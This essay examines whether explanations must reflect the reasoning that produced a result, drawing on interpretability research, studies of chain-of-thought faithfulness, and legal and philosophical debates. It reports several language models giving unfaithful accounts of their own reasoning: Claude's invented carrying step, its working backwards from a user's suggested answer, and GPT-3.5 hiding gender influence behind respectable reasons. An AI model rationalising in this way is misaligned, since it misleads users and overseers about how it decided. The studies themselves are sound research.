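# Whether explanations should follow the reasoning that produced a result

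## What it means for an explanation to follow the original reasoning

An explanation is faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning or computation that produced the result. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) traces this use of the word in computing back to 1985, but the issue is older and much wider than AI. A judge writes her opinion after she has made up her mind, and a mathematician publishes a proof that looks nothing like the months of work behind it. A reader can ask whether the stated reasons are the ones that led to the conclusion, and whether it matters if they are not. The question has become practical with AI systems because language models will explain any of their answers in fluent prose, and researchers can now compare those explanations with what happens inside some of the models.

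### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, can add two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. It does this neither by looking up sums in a huge memorised table nor by using the longhand method that children learn at school, two possibilities that Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) mentions.

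To trace the computation, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a second, more interpretable network to stand in for parts of the model. Its units, called features, often correspond to something a person can name, such as "this number ends in 9". For a given prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that fed into one another on the way to the answer.

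For 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. It runs through a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 and leads to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path uses only the final digits. One number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9, so the sum ends in 5. The model answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers also asked the model for the sum in an ordinary question, got the one-word answer 95, and asked how it got that answer. The model replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The researchers computed the graph for the 95 in this longer exchange too and found the same features as before.

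Part of the reply is close to the truth, because the model has something like a memorised table for one-digit sums and uses the entry for 6 + 9. But nothing in the paths that Lindsey and colleagues describe corresponds to carrying a 1, or to adding 3, 5 and 1, and the reply leaves out the rough estimate. In their view, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people write about carrying, and separately learned to add through whatever internal adjustments made its answers come out right.

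Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because a graph describes the stand-in network, they treat it as a hypothesis and test it by intervening in the original model. One such test involved the same 6 + 9 feature, which was also active when the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the model had to supply 1959 + 36, or 1995, as the year of publication. When the researchers swapped the 6 + 9 feature for a 9 + 9 feature, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature sets the last digit. The last-digit path therefore has good support. It is harder to establish that no carrying happens anywhere in the model, because the method, as Anthropic concedes, captures only a fraction of the total computation even on short prompts.

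The available evidence suggests that Claude gave a correct argument for 95 but an incorrect account of how it reached 95. A teacher would give the reply full marks, but it would mislead an engineer who wanted to know how Claude adds.

### Terms, and a refused loan

A result is whatever someone wants explained, such as an answer, a prediction, a decision or a theorem. In this case it is 95. The derivation is the reasoning or computation that actually produced the result, which for Claude means the two parallel paths. A justification is a set of reasons that support the result, whether or not they played a part in producing it. A justification is sound if its premises are true and its steps meet the standards of the subject, such as arithmetic or contract law. The schoolbook method is a sound justification of 95.

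A faithful explanation accurately represents the aspects of the derivation that it is presented as describing. Someone who names only the main factor behind a decision has not misdescribed the decision, provided that nobody presents that factor as the complete explanation. A justification is a rationalisation if someone presents it as the derivation when it was not. Claude's reply fits that description, though the word does not imply an intent to deceive here.

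A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness. If an engineer attaches a text generator to a model and trains the generator on explanations that people have written, its output will sound right because it has learned to sound right, but nothing ties that output to what the model did. They add that people cannot detect the difference by reading, since anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. The carrying story, for example, convinces people because it is how they would have done the sum themselves. This is harmless in arithmetic, but Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may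 be the worst case of all for her.

It also seems better to treat soundness and faithfulness as independent, though the literature is less clear on this point. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list soundness as one of four jointly necessary conditions for a faithful explanation. They also grant that it is "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason incorrectly. These claims are hard to reconcile. If a model reached its answer by a bad argument, an accurate account of what it did has to include that argument, and correcting it would make the account less faithful.

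A made-up loan shows that they can vary independently. A lender's model refuses an applicant. His debts exceed the lender's published limit, which is an acceptable ground for refusal. He also lives in a postal district where many past borrowers defaulted, and refusing him for that would be unacceptable, because it would hold his neighbours' record against him. The lender sends him a letter with a reason. Four things can happen:

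| | The stated reason justifies the refusal | The stated reason does not justify it |
|---|---|---|
| The letter is faithful | The model weighed his debts, and the letter cites his debts | The model weighed his postal district, and the letter cites the district |
| The letter is unfaithful | The model weighed his postal district, and the letter cites his debts | The model weighed his postal district, and the letter cites a missed payment that never happened |

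In the top right cell, the letter is accurate and damning, so the applicant has grounds to complain. In the bottom left cell, everything in the letter is true and the lender was entitled to refuse the loan. Yet someone with the same debts and a different address might have got it, and the applicant can't tell this from the letter. Claude's account of its addition also belongs in the bottom left cell.

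### Reasons that move people and reasons that count in favour

Philosophers developed a distinction for human action that applies here. A motivating reason is the reason that moved someone to act. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of acting, whether or not it moved anyone. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates the difference with John, who thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. A donation van visits his university every month. John has never given blood before, but he donates because he knows that the service will test his blood and notify him if he is carrying the disease. He could have gone to his doctor for a test but could not be bothered.

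John's motivating reason is intelligible, and if he tells the nurse about it he will have explained his action faithfully, but he will not have justified it. He knows that the doctor's test would have told him just as much without putting the people who receive his blood at risk, so Babic and colleagues conclude that he lacks good normative reasons for what he did. Had he told the nurse that hospitals are short of blood, he would have given a reason that does count in favour of donating (though the risk outweighs it in his case) but that had nothing to do with why he was there. The two kinds of reason can also coincide. If a person gives blood because hospitals are short of it, her motivating reason is also a normative one, and a truthful explanation from her both explains and justifies what she did.

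Only the structure of this account carries over to machines. Babic and colleagues themselves say that machines do not in general have readily discernible motivations, and it would be odd to say that a feature for numbers ending in 9 moved Claude in the way that idleness moved John. But the derivation plays the same role as the motivating reason, because it is what in fact produced the result. Whether the result was a good one, and on what grounds, is a separate question.

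Hans Reichenbach drew a similar distinction in the philosophy of science. His 1938 book *Experience and Prediction* separates the context of discovery, or how a thinker arrived at a result, from the context of justification, or how well the result is supported once it is set out in logical order. His example was the difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how he presents it to the public. Reichenbach left discovery to psychology and thought the theory of knowledge should deal only with justification.

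This distinction differs slightly from the one about John. A person who acts on a motivating reason sees it as a reason, whereas a discovery may begin with a lucky accident or a half-remembered picture that nobody would offer as a reason. The distinction also suits some results better than others. A published proof contains everything a reader needs to check the theorem, so leaving out the history of its discovery does not weaken the support for it. The same is true of the sum 36 + 59 = 95. It is at most partly true of the lender's letter, because the applicant can check that his debts exceed the limit but cannot tell from the letter whether the lender applies the limit to everyone.

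### Two questions about a piece of written reasoning

Language models now often write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People who ask whether a chain of thought is faithful may mean either of two things. Causal faithfulness means that the answer causally depended on the written reasoning, so that different text would have led to a different answer. Explanatory faithfulness means that the text correctly describes how the model arrived at its answer. The two often occur together, which is probably why people confuse them, but neither guarantees the other.

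An explanation can influence a model's answer and still misdescribe how the model reached it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23423, which the model cannot work out directly, and told it that a person had already got 4 as the final answer. The last step of the problem was to multiply by 5. The model wrote down 0.8 as the cosine, and the attribution graph shows that it got this number by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers varied the suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently ended up at the new suggestion. If the model does multiply the 0.8 it has written by 5 in the last step, its final answer depends on the text. But a reader who concludes that the model calculated a cosine has still been misled, because the model worked backwards from the suggested answer.

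On an easier problem, the same model's written reasoning matched its computation. Asked for the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it used the square root of 64, and the graph showed the same step. It still got 8 for the square root of 64 when the user made a wrong suggestion.

In the reverse case, a text correctly describes how an answer was reached but had no influence on it. A model produces its text in order, so an explanation that comes after the answer cannot have contributed to it, but the explanation can still be accurate. Suppose a driver brakes and then tells her passenger that a cyclist had pulled out. Her explanation is true if the cyclist is why she braked, even though it did nothing to stop the car. Anyone who defines faithfulness by causal dependence has to say that an explanation like this cannot be faithful.

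An explanation needs some connection to whatever drove the answer, or else it is accurate only by luck. Such a connection is possible in a language model because the attention layers move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so words that come after the answer can in principle draw on what the model computed before it. Whether a given model uses this information when it explains itself has to be tested, and in the addition case it evidently did not.

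Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, built their experiments around this possibility. They had 62 models explain their answers in both orders, explanation first and answer first, and put both kinds of explanation through the same test. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question, noted whether the model's answer changed, and looked to see whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. A model whose explanations mention the words that made a difference, and mention them more often than the words that made none, is getting something right about its own decisions, whenever it wrote the explanation. (It is a thin test of description, admittedly. An explanation can mention the right word and be wrong about what the word did.)

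Post-hoc explanations, which are produced after the result, can also come from outside the model. LIME, a widely used program, explains a complex model's decision by fitting a much simpler linear model that agrees with it on that case. Babic and colleagues imagine an applicant called Steve, who is refused a loan by a model and told, based on LIME's output, that a certain rise in income would have got him accepted. They call this a rationalisation. Another applicant, Stacey, would get a different linear model, because no single linear model can match the complex one everywhere. This is a strong objection if the lender presents the linear model as the way its own model decides. It is weaker if the lender tells Steve only that a higher income would have changed the decision in his case, and this is true. The explanation is then accurate but very limited. Babic and colleagues also warn that people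 who expected the model's real reasons lose faith in the system when they discover they were given something else. That seems right, but it is an argument for labelling such explanations honestly.

Barez and colleagues require a chain of thought to be sound, the conclusion to depend causally on the written steps, and the text to be complete, meaning that it discloses every causally critical factor, though not every internal operation. They classify the 36 + 59 report as a failure of completeness because it omits the lookup features, and say that in such cases causal dependence can still hold if the written reasoning has measurable effects on the conclusion. That could be true of a model that writes out the carrying and then answers, but not of the exchange that Lindsey and colleagues recorded, in which the model answered 95 before it gave its explanation. Barez and colleagues also describe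 this type of failure as "lossy, not false", which looks too generous here because the reply reported a carry for which the graph offers no evidence.

People who accept all of these distinctions can still disagree about how faithful an explanation must be. Some hold that faithfulness is required, at least wherever someone will rely on the explanation. Barez and colleagues take roughly this position when they argue that responsible deployment in sensitive fields requires auditing the reasoning behind a model's answers as well as the answers themselves. Babic and colleagues hold that justification is enough. They would trust a reliable model whose decisions people can defend on ethical grounds, even if nobody can readily understand how it reached them. A third view is that the right degree of faithfulness depends on the explanation's purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg lean this way, since they doubt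 that anyone will ever produce a strictly faithful interpretation of a model and would accept one that is faithful enough to be useful in practice.

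## What a reader can do only with the actual reasoning

Someone who only wants to know whether 36 + 59 is 95 can use any sound argument for it. Other readers want to know whether a model got a right answer for a bad reason, where to repair it when it fails, what it will do in the next case, or whether they have grounds to challenge its decision. These questions are about how the model reached its result, so a justification that played no part in that process will help answer them only by luck. This practical case for faithful explanations doesn't depend on any view about honesty or respect.

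### Finding a fault and repairing it

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) mentions a neural network for reading X-rays. Its developers, Zech and colleagues, noticed that it was picking up on the word "portable" in the images, which referred to the type of X-ray machine, not anything in the patient's body. Hospitals presumably use portable machines more often for patients too ill to leave their beds. If so, the word is a useful clue for as long as the hospital keeps labelling its images the same way.

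Suppose such a network flags a patient as having pneumonia, and an accompanying explanation points to a cloudy patch on the lung. The patch is there, a radiologist agrees that it indicates pneumonia, and the patient does have the disease. The explanation justifies the diagnosis well, but it doesn't reveal that the network relies on the label. The hospital may find out only when it buys new machines, the kind of change that Rudin warns can substantially reduce accuracy. Checking the network's answers more carefully beforehand would not have helped much, because they were right.

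Fixing a mistake also depends on knowing the reasoning that produced it. Suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku started getting the last digit of its sums wrong. Its explanation, that it carries the 1, describes a correct way to add. But an engineer who believed it would look for a carrying step, and Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of one. Using their graph, she would look instead at the features for pairs of final digits.

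Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical example with higher stakes. A self-driving car's vision system registers a cyclist but classifies him as a static sign, while the car's chain of thought reports "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who trust the text will try to work out why the system detected nothing, when in fact it detected the cyclist and then misclassified him. (This explanation isn't a sound justification, since its premise is false. But it would justify driving on if it were true, and an engineer with only the text to go on has no reason to doubt it.)

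Rudin's experience suggests that these benefits can be large. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included free-text repair tickets and accounts for cables dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The significant gains came from interpreting the models' results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. This is one researcher's account of one project, but it describes people improving a system because they could see what it was doing.

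### Predicting the next case

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, highly intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was excellent at solving problems. Across 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited the candidates' traits and skills in 85% of cases and their ages in 62%, but never their gender. One explanation was that the job requires problem-solving and only Candidate B was described as having that skill.

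A reader who took this explanation as the model's reasoning would expect the model to keep choosing B if the two candidates swapped genders and nothing else changed. Matton and colleagues made that swap, and the model chose A, now a woman, 70% of the time. One of its new explanations gave her age and experience as an advantage.

Problem-solving and experience are both respectable reasons for hiring a nurse, so neither explanation would alarm an employer. But the model could find respectable reasons for choosing either candidate, so knowing only that it can find some doesn't let a reader predict whom it will choose. To predict that, the reader needs an explanation that is faithful to the model's reasoning. Researchers have measured how well models' explanations of themselves support predictions across many such cases.

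An explanation can predict a system's behaviour well without describing how the system works. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested after release. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the program's scores, found that race helped account for them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data. A rule that mentions race could therefore predict the scores fairly accurately even if COMPAS itself used only age and criminal history. She thinks it is entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations.

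Rudin distinguishes matching a model's outputs from being faithful to its computation. This distinction also narrows the argument from prediction. An unfaithful explanation that matches the outputs can predict new cases as long as they resemble the old ones. It fails when the pattern changes and for people who don't fit it, such as someone whose age and record are unusual for their group. People most want a prediction in these cases, because they have no past decisions to go by.

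### Contesting a decision

People enter more than 130 factors into COMPAS by hand. Rudin calculates that if 1% of entries contain a typing error, more than half of all completed surveys will contain at least one. (If the errors are independent, it is about 73%.) She reports that such errors do occur and have sometimes determined bail decisions.

A defendant can get a wrong entry on his form corrected only if he learns that it counted against him. Suppose the court instead tells him that he is a high risk because of two earlier arrests. He checks, finds that he was arrested twice, and gives up. The arrests may well be a good reason to consider him a risk, but his score might have been lower without the typing error, and the explanation led him to check the wrong fact. Similarly, if the refused borrower's letter cites his debts but the model used his postal district, he could pay off the debts,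 apply again and be refused again.

It also helps to know what a system leaves out. COMPAS doesn't take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and judges are supposed to combine that with the score themselves. Rudin suspects that many of them don't know this. A defence lawyer who knows can argue that the offence was minor and that the score doesn't reflect it. She would lose that argument if an explanation justified the score by describing the crime. These examples show what people lose when they don't get the actual reasoning, though they don't settle what the law obliges a court or lender to disclose.

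### The judge's worst case, and Rudin's remedy

All four problems appear in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the judge and the prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for her because its faithfulness has legal consequences.

Jacovi and Goldberg don't spell out how the judge would fare with a different explanation or with none. With no explanation, she knows that she doesn't know the basis of the prediction, and she may give it little weight. An implausible explanation will probably make her suspicious of the model, whether or not the explanation is faithful. If a faithful explanation reveals a bad basis, she can disregard the prediction. Only a plausible, unfaithful explanation can hide a bad basis while giving her a reason to rely on the model. It won't always do harm, since the hidden basis may be acceptable, but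 neither the judge nor the defendant can tell when it is, and Jacovi and Goldberg cite evidence that even experts trust explanations too readily.

Rudin proposes building models that people can understand instead of attaching explanations to models that nobody can. The kind of explanation she criticises is a second model that imitates the original. If it imitated the original perfectly, the original would be unnecessary, so it must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong in a tenth of cases, a user facing a particular decision can't know whether this is one of them. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it supplies its own explanation.

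Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for data that already come as meaningful facts such as age or number of arrests. Her main example is a model with three rules. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. A defendant could check every input in a minute and work out the prediction by hand. Rudin suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

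Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. They point to attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weight the words in its input. Many researchers took these weights as a built-in explanation of which words mattered, but later work cast doubt on whether they were faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want explanations from supposedly interpretable models to pass the same tests as any others.

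This reply is right about attention but much weaker against the three-rule model. Attention weights are one part of a larger computation, so we need evidence that they reveal what drove the result. The three rules are the whole computation, so they can't misrepresent it. The more serious limit on Rudin's proposal is that nobody has a short list of rules that can do what a large language model does. Barez and colleagues, who favour research in her direction, describe recent language models that are easier to trace because most of their internal connections have been removed. They add that such a model would have to be far larger than an ordinary one to match its abilities, which is currently impractical.

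### What readers conclude from explanations

The case against unfaithful explanations depends on people believing them. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether people do. They asked 47 law students which facts a bail model should use and which it should ignore. Race and gender were the clearest ones to ignore. The researchers then showed 41 of the students either a model that used both, written out as readable rules, or one of three explanations of that model, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

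Only 9.1% of those who saw the actual rules said yes, as did 10% of those whose explanation mentioned race and gender. The other two explanations left out race and gender, and 70% and 88% of the students who saw them said yes. All three explanations agreed with the model's predictions at least 97% of the time, so comparing predictions would not have exposed the misleading ones. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. With only about ten students per version, the exact percentages are unreliable, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. When six other students could explore several explanations of the model, only one trusted it.

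*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) reports a similar result from a much smaller test. Three graduate students reviewed predictions of whether the person in a short biography was a physician or a surgeon, with highlighting to show which words the model had attended to. They saw 50 examples for each version of the highlighting. With the original highlighting, they judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With a misleading version, they judged that it had influenced none, although that model also relied on gender. They rated the misleading highlighting 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, not far below the 3.00 they gave the original.

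In both experiments the researchers set out to mislead people. The results show that explanations can mislead even readers with relevant training, but not how often this happens when nobody intends it. The experiments are also several years old and used simpler explanations than the fluent text people now get from language models.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people reading a model's written reasoning can tell which earlier sentences affected a later one. They took the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on school maths problems, removed one sentence at a time, had the model rewrite a later sentence, and recorded whether its meaning changed. Then they showed 80 people with university degrees 50 of these later sentences, each with four earlier ones, and asked which of the four would have changed the later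 sentence if removed. Participants averaged 29% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best of them got 48%. Taking the most popular answer to each question gave only 40%.

In one of the problems, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Without the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," the model would have written something different three sentences later, where it had noted that each sprint is 60 metres. This shows what prompted the model to write a particular sentence, but a reader usually wants to know what the final answer rests on. The study does establish that written reasoning can be part of the computation without readers being able to see how. They may therefore need to analyse even genuine reasoning before they can use it to find a fault or predict behaviour.

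Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people spot wrong answers that they can't check for themselves. They showed high school graduates eight hard problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants were in five groups of 25, and each group saw a different kind of explanation or none. The table gives the share of right and wrong answers that each group accepted. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the study's reported accuracy.

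| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | about 53% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | about 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | about 52% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 75% | about 58% |
| Arguments for and against, written afterwards | 68% | about 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures support a weaker claim. Both kinds of explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only two to five, which is a small difference in groups of this size. Participants who saw arguments on both sides, which were not presented as the model's reasoning, rejected the most wrong answers. A good set of arguments therefore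 helped people decide whether to accept an answer at least as well as the model's supposed reasoning did.

In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions in trust evaluation, the task of judging how far to trust someone or something. With a language model's explanations, their accuracy rose by 28.97% and their confidence by 24.73%, but these gains don't show that the explanations were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate why with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system because the highlighting looks sensible only when the answer is right, even though it has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

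People also seem unable to recognise unfaithful explanations. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which users trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones, as long as they saw each in isolation. So a reader who needs the actual reasoning can't rely on careful reading, and someone has to test the explanation against the model first.

### How much research depends on it

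Barez and colleagues tried to find out how often researchers treat a chain of thought as the reasoning that produced the answer and build on it. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers of at least eight pages that mentioned chain of thought in their abstracts, dating from April 2024 to June 2025. They had GPT-4o, a language model, read extracts from each paper and sort it into one of five levels, based mainly on which of its claims would become false if someone proved that chains of thought don't reflect the model's computation. Such a proof would undermine a paper whose method diagnosed a model's errors by reading its chain of thought, but not one that merely called its system "interpretable".

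GPT-4o put 217 of the 1,000 papers in the top two levels, meaning their main claims depend on the text being a faithful account of the reasoning. In 31 of these, safety or deployment depended on it too, for instance because the authors used the text to detect deception. The proportion in the top two levels was higher in some sensitive fields, with 14 of 35 medical papers and 14 of 37 papers on autonomous robots. The overall proportion did not fall over the period.

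The overall figure may be too high. A person classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two were within one level of each other on 80. But GPT-4o had put ten papers in the top two levels that the person had not, and the person thought nine of those made no claim about interpretability. If the sample resembled the full set, GPT-4o would have put about 22 of the 100 in those levels, so the ten would be nearly half of them. The true share could therefore be well below 217 in 1,000, unless GPT-4o also missed papers that belonged there. Barez and colleagues did extra checks for the sensitive fields, partly by hand, so the medical figure may be more reliable, although 35 papers is not many.

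Even if only half of the 217 papers used methods that need faithful text, that would be a substantial number. A researcher who uses unfaithful text to diagnose errors will correct the wrong ones, like the engineers with the misreported cyclist.

### Where the argument stops

This argument for faithfulness gives a reason to prefer the actual derivation to a good justification only if someone needs to find a hidden basis, repair the system, predict its behaviour or challenge its decision. A student who wants to understand why 36 + 59 is 95 is better off with an explanation of carrying than with a description of the two parallel paths Claude uses to add the numbers.

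Where one of the uses does apply, people need to know how the result was derived, and an explanation is only one way to find out. Matton and colleagues discovered the role of gender by swapping the candidates' genders, without using the model's explanations. An employer could do the same, but she would have to think of gender first. Gender is an obvious thing to test in hiring, but few people would have thought to test whether an X-ray model relied on the word "portable", and a faithful explanation would have included it.

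The same explanation can also be enough for one person and useless to another. A radiologist reading a single scan can look at the cloudy patch and decide for herself whether the patient has pneumonia, but a hospital manager who is about to replace the X-ray machines needs to know about the label.

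## Arguments for valuing faithfulness for its own sake

People usually want the actual derivation of a result for a practical purpose, such as finding a fault or challenging a decision. A case with no practical purpose makes it easier to judge whether the derivation also has value for its own sake.

Suppose someone steals Omar's bicycle and his insurer refuses to pay. Omar and the insurer take the dispute to an arbitrator, Dana. The policy covers a theft only if the owner reports it within 30 days and used a lock from the insurer's list. Omar waited 45 days, and his lock isn't on the list. Either fact is enough to defeat his claim. Dana rules against him because he reported the theft late, and she notices the lock only when she sits down to write to him. She could write "I rejected your claim because you reported the theft too late" or "I rejected your claim because your lock is not on the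 list".

Either letter gives Omar a sound justification that he can check in a minute. Dana retires that afternoon, so nobody needs to predict or improve her rulings. Nobody can appeal this one or use it as a precedent. Omar has given up cycling and has no use for advice about deadlines or locks. The only difference is that the letter about the date gives her actual reasoning. Does she still have a reason to prefer it?

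Many people will feel that she does. That feeling is weak evidence, because people learn to dislike false explanations that do harm, and the dislike may carry over to a harmless one. Four arguments might support the feeling.

### The meaning of "why"

One argument starts from what people ask for when they ask for an explanation:

- Someone who asks why Dana rejected the claim is asking what led her to reject it.
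- Only a true answer to that question explains her decision.
- The letter about the lock gives a false answer.
- So the letter about the lock does not explain her decision.

Similarly, if a man died of a stroke, a doctor who attributes his death to a heart attack hasn't explained it, even if the man's heart was so weak that it would have killed him within a week. Even Babic and colleagues, who think that justification is enough, say that an effective explanation requires motivating reasons, though they dispute whether people need such an explanation.

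But people who ask "why" may want different things. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) distinguishes three kinds of explanation. An intentional explanation gives motivating reasons, and a normative explanation gives normative reasons. A causal explanation may cite something that was nobody's reason, as when Aruna fails to collect her friend from the airport because she is ill. If Omar asks why his claim failed, he may only want to know whether the policy lets the insurer keep its money, and the lock is a truthful answer.

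Even when people do ask what moved someone, the right answer depends on the alternative they have in mind. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of Elmo, who drank some water because he was thirsty. His thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea, which he hates. So the meaning of "why" commits a speaker to answering the other person's question truthfully, and that question is only sometimes about the derivation.

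Suppose Omar does ask what led Dana to her decision. The argument shows that the letter about the lock doesn't tell him, but not why he should have an explanation at all. To show that, its defender must add that understanding what happened is worthwhile even when nobody can do anything about it. This is plausible. Even after the funeral, families want to know what a relative died of, and historians study the motives of people whose decisions nobody can now reverse. If Omar is curious in the same way, only the letter about the date will satisfy him. That is a reason to prefer that letter regardless of its usefulness, but it is a slight reason in a dispute about a bicycle, and Omar's curiosity alone doesn't oblige Dana to satisfy it.

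### Honesty and labelling

An argument from honesty promises an obligation:

- To give something as the reason for a decision is to assert that it led to the decision.
- Dana knows that the lock did not lead to hers.
- It is wrong to assert what one knows to be false, even when this does no harm.
- So it would be wrong for Dana to send the letter about the lock.

Every fact the letter gives about the lock is correct, and only the word "because" makes the letter false. *Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman, 2008) points out that ordinary moral thinking treats truthfulness as an independent limit on what people may do, not merely as a way to get good outcomes. On that view, Dana has a clear reason not to send the letter. A strict consequentialist, who judges acts by their results alone, will deny that a harmless falsehood is wrong.

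Jacovi and Goldberg make a related charge against AI systems that aim for plausible explanations. People sometimes explain a decision to persuade the listener that it was right. But someone who asks how a model reached its decision wants to understand the process, not to be persuaded, even if the decision was correct. Training a model to sound convincing therefore serves an aim that its users don't share. When the model is also wrong, they compare the difference this aim makes to the difference between an innocent mistake and an intentional lie. They conclude that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue.

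They illustrate the worry with a system that classifies film reviews in two stages. The first stage selects some words, and the second uses only those words to decide whether the review is positive or negative. Suppose the developers trained the first stage to select the words that people would highlight, and it receives the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose also that "Iran" is more strongly associated with negative reviews in the data than "disappointed" is. The first stage can then reach a negative verdict because of "Iran" but pass only "disappointed" to the second stage. A user will think the system made the forgivable mistake of giving one word too much weight. Researchers would ordinarily call the highlighting faithful, since the second stage saw only that word.

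"Lie" is a strong word for this, because a liar believes that what she says is false, and the system in the example need not have any beliefs. The charge fits people better, since developers who train a system to sound right without checking whether its explanations are true are careless with the truth, and so is a lender who sends out the resulting text as its own reasons.

But Dana can avoid the falsehood without telling Omar about the date. She could write, "Your lock is not on the list, which is enough to defeat your claim under the policy. This is not how I reached my decision." Honesty is therefore a reason to reject the original letter about the lock, but not a reason to prefer the letter about the date to this one.

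Jacovi and Goldberg propose a similar remedy for their two-stage system, which they call predict-select-verify. The model first makes its prediction from the full text. A second component then selects some of the words, and the model must make the same prediction from those words alone. Users can take the highlighted words as evidence for the prediction. The model may have relied on other words too, but the system doesn't present the selection as complete. The method deliberately selects this evidence after the prediction, and it doesn't mislead users who understand that.

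Leaving out the word "because" would not be enough. Schwartzman repeats a story about Saint Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when his persecutors came the other way and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied, and rowed past them. His answer was true, but it deceived them. If Dana writes only that the claim fails and that the lock isn't on the list, Omar will probably assume that the lock was her reason. She needs to add a sentence that prevents this, and he has to take it in. A warning may not be enough, as it wasn't for most of the law students who saw a misleading explanation in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study.

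If Omar then asks Dana outright what made her decide, she can decline to answer without lying. Whether she may decline depends on whether she owes him an answer, which a ban on falsehood doesn't determine.

### What a decider owes the person affected

Some people think that she does owe him one, because she had power over him:

- Anyone who exercises power over other people owes them reasons for what they do with it.
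- The reasons they owe are the ones that actually moved them.
- So Dana owes Omar the information that she ruled against him because of the date.

Lawyers have debated this mainly about judges, under the name of judicial candour. Much of the case for candour is practical. Krotoszynski (2022), in *On the Importance of Being Earnest*, values sincere reason-giving because it constrains judges' discretion. Fallon (2017), in *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, calls David Shapiro's 1987 article *In Defense of Judicial Candor* a classic. Shapiro also appeals to restraint on judges' power, and to public trust. He admits that he may be arguing for "nothing more than a species of rule-utilitarianism", in which candour is valuable because of its cumulative effect over many cases. Under such a rule, Dana should send the letter about the date, but only because arbitrators in general do better by following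 the rule. The opposing arguments are often practical too. Critics say that judges must sometimes sacrifice candour to keep a court united or to get the public to comply with an unpopular judgment.

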